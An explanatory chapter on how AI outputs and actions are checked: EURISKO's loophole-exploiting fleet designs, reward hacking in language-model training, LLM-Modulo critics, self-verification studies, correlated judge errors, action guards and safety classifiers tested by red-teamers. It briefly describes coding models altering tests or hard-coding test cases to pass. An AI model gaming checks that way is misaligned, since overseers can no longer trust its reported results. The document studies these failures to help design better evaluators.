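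Outsiders had trouble working out which part of such a system deserved the credit. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's first program, AM, as an example of research built on impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and argued that its techniques were obscure. Lenat agreed with their general point and admitted some sloppiness in his thesis. He explained that he had often combined several of the listed heuristics into one block of code, so AM had about 150 rules, counted as separate pieces of code, and some were very large. Bobrow (1981), in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, had already complained to him that the amount of advertising in a draft obscured the results.

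Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. That seems harsh on Lenat, who spent years on the question. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) describes Lenat's attempts to explain and fix AM's problems as a novelty in a field that usually abandoned a program after a handful of examples. But Lenat was explaining his own program, and few others could check his account because he kept EURISKO's source code to himself.

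The code turned up after Lenat's death in 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* (White_Flame, 2023) describes finding it among his old Stanford files, which had been password-protected during his lifetime. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, gives instructions for running it on a current version of the Lisp system Lenat used. These pages show that a working program survives, but neither examines H59 or the protected code, so Lenat's paper is still the main evidence for both.

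### A fixed evaluator with errors

EURISKO's greatest success shows a second fault, which the protected code could not have prevented. In the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun, which the game's designers had also calculated was the best sort of fleet. Lenat won the tournament with 96 ships that EURISKO had designed, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, his fleet destroyed the enemy in five exchanges of fire and had almost half its ships left.

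EURISKO searched for designs that scored well under the rules of the game, and some of the best designs depended on unrealistic parts of those rules. It could not change the rules or the result of a battle.

| Rule or feature of the game | EURISKO's design |
|---|---|
| A hit on the crew cuts it to the next lower power of ten | Ships that needed 99 people carried 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect |
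| The scheme for inflicting damage is unrealistic | Most ships carried one laser, just to absorb damage |
| A fleet can withdraw damaged ships and repair them | One tiny ship, almost impossible to hit, could hold the front while the rest recovered |

Lenat pointed out that exploiting loopholes was acceptable here because the aim was to win the tournament. The same designs would have been useless to a navy that wanted advice on real ships.

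The two faults need different fixes. H59 corrupted the record, so the remedy was to take away its access to it. The fleet left the record untouched, so the organisers had to correct the rules instead. For example, they banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the tiny ship almost worthless.

Evaluating the same candidate again with a clean copy of the evaluator can help tell the faults apart. H59's score would drop sharply if its credit were recalculated from an accurate history of which rules had run, but the fleet would win again under a fresh copy of the 1981 rules.

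### The same faults in training language models

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, has a similar loop. The model produces many answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

Suppose a model has to repair a program and the evaluator runs a set of tests. If the model can edit the tests or the code that reports their results, it has the same kind of access as H59, and deleting a failing test raises its score as effectively as fixing the bug. Running a copy of the tests that the model cannot change removes this option. A program that merely stores the expected answers would still pass, which is the second fault. Testing the program on inputs the model has not seen remedies this. Some coding models have altered tests, and others have written code that handles only the cases in the tests.

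The second fault is harder to repair when the evaluator is another language model, because nobody can list all its errors in advance. The evaluator may give higher scores to answers that are long, confident or written by the same model. Cheng describes one such error, complaining that preference training rewards agreement with the user.

Even a rare flaw can come to dominate training. In an invented example, one answer in a thousand initially has an irrelevant feature that the judge always accepts, and the judge accepts 20% of the others. Each round of training makes each kind of answer as common as it was among the accepted answers, so the odds of an answer having the feature multiply by five. They start at 1 to 999 and reach 3,125 to 999 after five rounds, when 76% of the answers have the feature. The judge's error rate on random answers at the start would have given little warning of this.

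Real training changes a model more gradually, and the acceptance rate for honest answers should rise as the model improves, which would slow the takeover. Developers can also check samples independently and stop training when the judge's scores rise but the results of those checks do not. Retraining the judge to reject the feature helps until the model finds another flaw. Similarly, after the war game's organisers closed the loopholes of 1981, EURISKO found new ones and won again in 1982.

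## Language models with external critics

A flawed judge can do harm even if nobody trains a model against it, because a system that returns whatever its judge accepts will also return the bad answers it accepts by mistake. An ordinary program can be the judge when someone can state exactly what makes an answer acceptable. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed building planning systems on this principle. It argued that language models were good at suggesting plans but could not determine whether the plans would work.

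### The LLM-Modulo loop

Their design, LLM-Modulo, is a form of generate-and-test in which the test returns comments. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, applied it to travel requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. The system handles a request like this in five steps:

1. An outer program sends the model the request, data on flights, hotels and restaurants, and instructions about the format. The model writes an itinerary.
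2. A format critic checks that other programs can read the itinerary and that no entry is missing.
3. The other critics each check one condition. One adds up the cost, another checks the transport, and another looks for repeated restaurants.
4. A controller collects the critics' comments and adds them to the prompt. If the draft costs $1,550, the new prompt points out that it is over budget.
5. The model writes another itinerary. The loop ends when every critic accepts the draft or when the system reaches its limit, which was ten rounds in these tests.

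Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which check correctness, from soft critics, which assess matters such as style. A language model can serve as a soft critic, but a plan must pass every hard critic. A critic may simply reject the plan, identify one fault, list every fault or suggest a change.

People help to describe the domain and clarify the request, but they do not prompt the model between rounds. That would take too much of their time, and someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may supply the solution without noticing. (Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to unconscious cues from the people asking the questions.)

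### What acceptance guarantees

If the hard critics are sound, every plan the system returns meets the conditions they check, however unreliable the model is. But a suitable trip may still exist even if ten drafts fail.

The conditions may also be incomplete. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) included a task in which the model had to arrange meetings with as many friends as possible. Apart from the format check, the only critic looked for clashes of time and place. A schedule that met one friend out of five could satisfy that critic even if a better schedule existed.

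The critics themselves may contain mistakes. When Gundawar, Verma and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the travel critics, the code needed only small corrections to match the existing versions. A less obvious error, such as omitting the return flight from the total cost, would have let the system approve trips over budget. TWEAK's guarantee likewise depended on the accuracy of the user's descriptions.

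NOAH's critics repaired the faulty parts of a plan themselves and left the rest alone. LLM-Modulo's critics normally just report faults, and the model writes a new plan. Because the controller collects all their comments, the model can deal with several faults at once, for instance by choosing a hotel that is both cheaper and nearer the station. It may also spoil parts of the plan that were fine. But NOAH could get stuck with an early repair, and LLM-Modulo cannot, because the model can change any part of the plan in the next round.

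### Travel and scheduling in 2024

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues compared single answers from three models with their results after up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo. The table shows the percentage of requests each model solved, with the single-answer result first.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries (180 requests) | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
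| Trips through several cities (1,600) | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting friends (1,000) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Finding a time for a meeting (1,000) | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The critics helped every model on every task, but they could not make up for a generator that rarely proposed a good plan. With the critics, GPT-4o went from no correct answers to six on the 200 ten-city trips.

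The comparison also favours LLM-Modulo because its critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs. In effect, the model could submit ten drafts to these programs and get comments on each, while the single-answer method allowed only one attempt. Anyone planning real trips this way would first have to write critics as good as those programs.

In the earlier travel test, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues tried different sets of critics with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which solved none of the 180 requests without help. It solved 2 with the format critic alone, 5 with the critics for common-sense conditions, and 9 with all the critics. The numbers are small, but the critics seem to have worked better together.

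### GPT-4 as its own critic

Nobody would have to write critics if the model could check its own plans. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could check its own answers to four kinds of problem in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, points joined by a line must have different colours. The other two were the blocks world and a "mystery" version of it that disguises the names of the actions.

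The table shows what percentage of 100 problems were solved. The sound verifiers were ordinary programs. For the blocks problems, the team used VAL, which follows a plan step by step and checks that every action is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier names the first fault | Sound verifier, 15 tries, no comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
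| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocks world | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery blocks world | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking made the results worse on three of the four problems, mainly because GPT-4 rejected good answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A system that does this discards correct answers and keeps trying until it runs out of rounds. GPT-4's comments on colourings were also unreliable and often mentioned lines that did not exist.

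The last column shows how well GPT-4 did with a sound verifier that gave no comments. The model received the same prompt each time, and the verifier picked out a correct answer if one appeared. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from many guesses and a reliable way to choose among them. The blocks world is a partial exception, since GPT-4 solved 87% of problems there when the verifier named the first fault, against 60% when the verifier only reported that the plan was wrong.

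More guesses have diminishing returns, however. GPT-4 solved 40% of the colouring problems within 15 tries. If all the problems had been equally hard, with a 16% chance of success at every try, it would have solved about 93% of them, so it must have failed repeatedly on many of the same graphs.

### Whether language models still cannot plan

Kambhampati and colleagues claimed in their paper's title that language models can't plan, partly because only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked in experiments. They also argued from principle that a model cannot be reasoning properly, because it spends the same time on each piece of text however hard the question is. They thought it was more likely retrieving plans that resembled its training text, since disguising the names in a problem ruined its results but would not affect an ordinary planner.

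That argument is weaker for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and can write more of them for a harder problem. But *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, a July 2025 benchmark study of nine models, found that even the best did not plan robustly.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and an updated version covers models from 2026. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including blocks problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. The next table shows the number of problems solved. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem.

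| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which may have helped it in four domains. But it lost only seven problems across the four domains it never recognised, so memory of familiar puzzles cannot explain most of its success.

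It solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making problems, compared with 31 for the best conventional planner, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover problems, compared with 34 for the best conventional planner. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds, while the language models used far more computing power and energy.

An external check is still useful despite these results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the problems and VAL could identify with certainty which plans worked. Planning during a long conversation may also be harder than solving a fully specified puzzle. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites a travel benchmark with up to fifteen user messages and more than 150 tool calls, on which success rates were at most 50% on easy problems and below 10% on hard ones. Those scores come from earlier tests, so the newest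 models may do better.

### Learning to check plans

The claim that models cannot check their own plans was also too strong. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, criticise its own plans for problems with three to five blocks. Self-critique raised its success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a majority vote over five judgements of each plan. With VAL as the critic, the rate was 91.5%.

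The improvement depended on the prompt, which had the model take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state, essentially as VAL does. On problems with three to seven blocks, this procedure raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5%. A prompt simply to evaluate the plan by reasoning about it left the rate almost unchanged, at 57.5%. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly accepting bad plans, whereas GPT-4 had mainly erred by rejecting good colourings.

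This method needs explicit rules for the model to follow, and the blocks world has them. Kambhampati and colleagues had also suggested that a model would need to learn from examples of corrections as well as correct answers. Later work fits that suggestion. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes small models that became much better at checking solutions, including those of other models, after being trained specifically to check them. *Guided Verifier* (2026) reports that training a model to reason better did not improve its checking as much.

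A model may also fail to use the checking ability it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors when they came from an outside source. Giving the answer back to the model in a new conversation can help, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

### From proof checkers to model judges

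Critics vary greatly in reliability. The most reliable are proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. A language model can write the proof in any way, because a persuasive explanation does not affect whether the checker accepts it.

A recent example concerns polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of polygons. The Hirsch conjecture stated that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polytope is never more than its number of faces minus its number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is the number needed to reach the opposite corner. Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* recounts that Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2012 with a polytope in 43 dimensions. The weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture allowed longer paths,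 as long as their length grew no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of this version too. Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026) that Lean accepted the proof.

Checkers can also verify a single complicated object. *A Formal Disproof of Hirsch Conjecture* describes how the proof checker Coq confirmed one of the counterexamples to the original conjecture by computing its corners, edges and longest path. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. Anthropic's Claude Fable had helped to find the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it the same day with another proof checker,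 Isabelle.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone had defined "polytope" too loosely, Lean could have accepted a valid proof about the wrong shapes. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

Tests and simulators show what happens only in the cases they run. In Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model writes rules for Soar from a description in ordinary English. Soar runs the rules on a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and a language model then turns the record of the run into advice for the next attempt. Over 86% of attempts produced working rules. Running the rules exposed errors that a reader might miss, but success on this puzzle does not show that a rule would work elsewhere.

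A separate model can judge matters that nobody has managed to write rules for. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could find mistakes, such as switching off a microwave that was never on, in records of household tasks. In a single pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the mistakes, while hand-written rules found 22%. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised the best result to 90%, but a fifth of the judge's objections in that setup were wrong.

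Model judges can also be inconsistent. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models at checking proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Better prompts closed much of the gap. A judge also needs the right evidence. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model did not object to a bad answer until it received the three source passages behind it.

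The model that produced an answer is usually its least reliable critic, unless it has a procedure as explicit as Bohnet and colleagues' prompt. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Selecting the answer a model prefers could therefore discard the better one.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

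A judge's error rate matters less than whether the judge and the generator make the same mistakes. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a judge accepts all the correct ones. If the judge misses 10% of the errors at random, it accepts 20 wrong answers.

Now suppose that 120 of the 200 errors come from false beliefs that the judge shares. It accepts all of those, and it misses 10% of the other 80, so 128 wrong answers get through. Adding another judge of the same kind hardly helps:

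| Judge's errors | Wrong answers among those one judge accepts | Wrong answers among those two judges accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the generator's | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 2 of 802 (0.2%) |
| Partly shared with the generator | 128 of 928 (13.8%) | 121 of 921 (13.1%) |

A developer could easily overlook this. Tested on the mistakes of some unrelated model, both judges might miss 10% and look equally good.

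Generating more candidates does not solve the problem either. If a model gives the right answer once in 100 tries, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts twice in 100, then two-thirds of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many candidates there are. With a sound verifier, more tries can only help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that a majority vote among a model's answers fails when many of them contain the same misconception.

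Different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, although random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Using another company's model as the judge may therefore help less than it seems to.

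Using the same model to write and check an answer works even worse. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows a problem. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of the other models, even though they judged each answer in a new conversation and were not told which model had written it.

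Asking the model to solve the problem again with the answer hidden did not provide an independent check, because the model made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time. A better method was to turn the disagreement between two answers into one specific question about the image, which the model answered without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the errors that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the correct answers. These were small models on an unusually difficult kind of question, so the figures may not be typical of the strongest models.

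### Gates before judges

Exact checks and model judges fail in different ways, so *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes keeping them separate and recording what each contributes. The design is for agents that alternate between reasoning and using a tool. A *gate* is an ordinary program that checks something definite, such as whether an answer is empty or has the right type. A *judge* is a language model that answers one question no gate can settle, and it sees only work that has passed the gates. A controller enforces their decisions. If the agent runs out of attempts, it stops and reports which check failed.

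In a small pilot, agents answered questions that required them to combine facts from four places. In one question, they had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the coast of a certain continent for England. All the agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| Agent | Runs | Correct | Gave no answer or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Basic agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
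| Agent with gates | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Agent with gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent with gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The gates rejected work 24 times, which led to eight corrections, while the judges rejected it three times, which led to one. The gates also required no extra calls to a model. But the agents with gates also had controls on the loop, including a block on repeating the same action. The basic agents tended to call one tool over and over, so this block alone might explain much of the difference. The test also had only five questions, and the agent with gates gave the same results when it repeated them, so its eight successes amount to four questions out of five.

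The planner did harm because no check covered the whole plan. In the question about the navigator, one step returned the wrong person, and the next step treated that person as a region and returned James Cook. Each result passed its own gates because it was non-empty, had the right type and appeared in the source text. A gate that compared each step's output with the input the next step required could have stopped the chain, but the pilot had none.

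The pilot was a weak test of the judges because its model never gave a confident wrong answer. In informal runs with larger models, wrong answers became more fluent. Some passed every gate, but a judge rejected them because the evidence did not support them. The judge made only one correction in the pilot, after an agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer and all seven gates let it through. Afoud and Wu then wrote a gate for this in three lines of code. They recommend using judges heavily during development, turning any recurring fault into a gate, and reserving judges in the finished system for questions of meaning.

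## Guards that block an AI agent's actions

A *guard* is a component that can block or change an AI agent's action before the agent carries it out. When a verifier rejects a travel plan, the planner only has to write another draft. But an agent that can run commands, send payments or delete files may do damage that no later check can undo, so the check has to come before the action.

### The ethical governor

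In 2009 Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. They named it after the device that limited the speed of James Watt's steam engines. Their governor sat between the software that chose the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carried it out, and tested every proposal to use a weapon.

The governor first turned data from sensors and maps into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the mission area", and put them on a blackboard like the one in Hearsay-II. It then compared these statements with two sets of constraints. The prohibitions came from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and if even one applied, the robot could not fire. The obligations, such as engaging enemy convoys, came from the orders alone, and at least one had to apply. Finally, the governor looked for a way of attacking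 that kept the expected harm to bystanders within a limit, which rose with the importance of the target. If it found none, it blocked the attack.

In one simulation, Arkin's group set a drone to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor would have an attack to block. The drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, the governor blocked the attack and sent the drone's planner the prohibition that applied.

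The design depended on the robot's perception system to tell soldiers from civilians and estimate how certain it was. Arkin's group called this a major assumption but thought it would eventually hold. The governor could only compare the certainty with a threshold set before the mission. If the perception system classified a group of farmers as soldiers with high certainty, the governor would apply the rules for soldiers.

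The design also assumed that people could turn law into logical conditions. The law in the cemetery case protects cultural property from attack. The governor's version blocked an attack if the robot had identified a target and the target was near a cultural landmark. This condition is different because it also protects soldiers standing beside a monument. Someone also has to decide what distance counts as near and which places to put on the map. If the cemetery had not been on the map, this prohibition would not have applied.

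### Rules on an agent's tool calls

Guards on language-model agents also sit between the decision and the action. An agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests to run a command, send a message or change a file. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules that a program enforces on these calls while the agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a list of checks, and an enforcement that follows if every check is true. The guard can end the task, ask a person, carry out an action fixed in advance, or have the language model reconsider.

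Suppose a company's agent receives the request "Customer 4417 has left, so free up the storage." The company has this rule:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to run a command.
- **Check:** the command deletes files, and the files belong to a customer.
- **Enforce:** ask an employee.

The proposed deletion then goes through the guard as follows:

1. The model proposes a command that deletes the folder for customer 4417. The files are still intact.
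2. The guard intercepts the command and runs the two checks on it.
3. The first check finds a deletion command. The second finds that the folder is in the customer archive. Both are true, so the rule applies.
4. The guard pauses the agent and shows the command to an employee.
5. The employee remembers that this customer is disputing a bill, and refuses. The task ends with the files still in place.

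If the rule ended the task outright, nobody would have to wait, but the agent could never delete a customer's files, even when the customer wanted it to. If the rule made the model reconsider, the agent might move the folder to cheaper storage instead, but the model that proposed the deletion would still be making the decision.

The guard blocks a command only when every check is true. If the first check fails to detect a deletion, the command runs. The ethical governor had the opposite default, because the robot could not fire unless an obligation applied. A company can get the governor's default by blocking every command except those on an approved list, but this also blocks more harmless commands.

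Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent that writes and runs code, giving it 30 instructions in each of 25 risky categories. The agent refused some of these by itself and tried to run 422 programs. In two categories, the programs lacked the fault the instructions asked for. In the others, the rules stopped 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the misses were in a single category, code that can leak secrets through side effects such as its running time. The researchers inspected the programs that the rules had stopped and let 58 of them, about one in six, through as harmless. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the rule against deleting them was never tested.

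The researchers also tested the guard on a simulated household robot. Without the guard, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With it, the robot carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the guard seems to have stopped it from completing about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it could otherwise do. The perfect score on hazards is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk.

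The checks took between one and three milliseconds, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds on average. A rule that requires an employee's response can take much longer to check, because the employee may not be available.

### Shields computed from a model

A *shield* blocks dangerous actions without needing a separate rule for each one. Its designer supplies a formal model of the environment that lists the possible states and what each action can lead to, then marks some states as forbidden. A program works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the agent might be unable to avoid them. When the agent proposes an action, the shield checks the model and blocks the action if it could lead to any of those states.

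A robot in a corridor, for example, must never run out of power away from its charger. Moving one metre uses one unit of charge, and so does waiting for the same time. A robot two metres from the charger with one unit left still has power, but it will run out whatever it does next. Working backwards in this way, the program finds that the robot is safe only if it has at least as many units of charge as metres to travel back. If a robot three metres away with four units went one metre further, it would be four metres away with three units. The shield therefore blocks that move while the robot still has four units left. The shield calculates these warning states before the robot makes any mistakes, whereas Minsky's censors would have had to learn them from mistakes.

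The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If crossing a carpet uses two units per metre and the model doesn't account for that, the robot can obey the shield and still get stranded. Models also grow quickly, since 40 true-or-false facts give about a trillion possible states. Many large models can be represented compactly, but that doesn't help if nobody can describe the environment. A shield could stop an agent from deleting the last copy of a file, because files and backups are easy to model, but it could take the billing dispute into account only if someone had put disputes in the model.

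### Trained classifiers

Some harms are hard to define by listing commands or states. Whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon depends on the answer's meaning, and a rule that looked for the names of chemicals would also block many harmless homework questions. A guard can instead use a *safety classifier*, a model that learns from examples to score text for harmfulness, and block a request or stop a reply when the score passes a threshold. Programmers can't trace the classifier's mistakes to a faulty line of code.

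Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial conversations based on a "constitution", a written description of what to allow and what to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes each piece of text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each piece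 of text, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe was hard because each label applied to a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge a reply as the model writes it. Two conversations may open with the same harmless question about solvents before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the harm score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not stop a reply.

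The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a larger classifier rather than refusing them itself. The guard then decides whether to refuse them using a weighted average of the two scores. The larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with those of a second separate classifier, which may explain why the probe and the larger classifier worked so well together. However, the larger classifier never receives exchanges that the probe misses.

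The next table compares four versions. A failure is serious if a tester got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Guard | Computation (first version = 100) | Serious failures found | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
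| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last version in the table needs much less computation than the first. If the first needed about as much as the 2025 system, the last adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

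The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first version's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. With considerable effort, expert testers outside the main programme also found ways past the third version that worked on most of the forbidden questions.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. But even the oldest design in their table flags only 0.073%, so most of the drop must come from something other than the probe. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the guard scored real traffic without blocking it. It counts every flag, including any that were correct, so the rate of false blocks may be lower.

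### When almost every request is harmless

When harmful requests are rare, a guard that wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless requests can still be wrong in most of its blocks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the guard catches every harmful one. In a million requests, it correctly blocks 100 and wrongly blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are mistakes.

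| False-block rate | Harmless requests blocked per million | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 |

How many harmless actions a guard can acceptably block depends on the harm it prevents. Refusing 100 chemistry questions may be justified if it keeps one person from making a nerve agent, but blocking 100 refunds to stop one mistaken refund probably isn't. Asking a person for approval is less disruptive than refusing, but an employee who has approved 99 harmless deletions in a row may not read the hundredth request carefully.

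False blocks also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a working chemist might be wrongly blocked every week while most users never are.

False blocks are a bigger problem for agents because they take many actions in one task. If an agent takes 200 actions per task and the guard has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, it will interrupt 87% of harmless tasks at least once. At 0.05%, it will interrupt about 10%. In practice, false blocks probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some tasks would have few interruptions and others would be nearly impossible.

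Checking in two stages helps with this. It is acceptable for the probe to flag 5.5% of the traffic because fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged exchanges ends in a refusal. The company with the customer archive could do the same, using a quick rule to flag every deletion and a slower check to look for open disputes and missing backups. An employee would then review only the cases that still looked doubtful. If the slower check ran out of time, the guard should keep the files, since assuming the deletion was safe would repeat the mistake of Haddawy's car.

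### Turning a policy into rules

A company's written policy might be "Do not delete a customer's files without good reason." No program can evaluate "good reason" directly, so someone has to replace it with conditions such as a closed account, no open dispute and a wait of 90 days. An administrator can write these conditions, or a language model can draft them for a person to approve.

Wang and colleagues tried the second method with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, giving it a description of each agent and some example rules. For code, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases to learn from, and its rules stopped 87% of the rest. For a simulated self-driving car, its rules prevented lawbreaking in five of eight traffic scenarios, while human-written rules prevented it in all eight.

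The figures for the household robot are harder to interpret because the paper describes one of them in two conflicting ways. It reports that the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. If so, nearly all the actions they stopped were dangerous, but they missed 29% of the dangerous ones. The paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would mean that the rules missed only about 4%.

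The examples of what went wrong are more informative than the totals, and they show three kinds of error:

- **A wrong rule** forbids the wrong thing. From a vague instruction about preventing harm from liquids, o1 wrote a rule that banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant.
- **A missing rule** leaves a danger uncovered. The law required the car to keep to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1 wrote a limit only for the fast lane.
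- **An unobservable term** makes a rule depend on something the guard cannot detect. A robot should not heat a kettle full of wine, but a guard that receives only the word "kettle" cannot tell what is inside.

The kettle could belong under either of the last two headings. If the robot filled it, that step is in the record of its actions, and a better rule could use it. If someone else filled it, rewording the rule won't help. The robot would need a way to inspect the contents, or an instruction to leave any kettle alone until it knows what is inside.

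All three problems could arise with the customer's files. A rule that requires asking about every deletion in the archive is wrong if the archive also holds temporary copies that the system deletes each night. If the company keeps some customer records in a database and its rules cover only files, a rule is missing. And a rule that allows deletion with the customer's consent doesn't help if the customer consented by telephone and nobody recorded it. Better record-keeping would fix this last problem.

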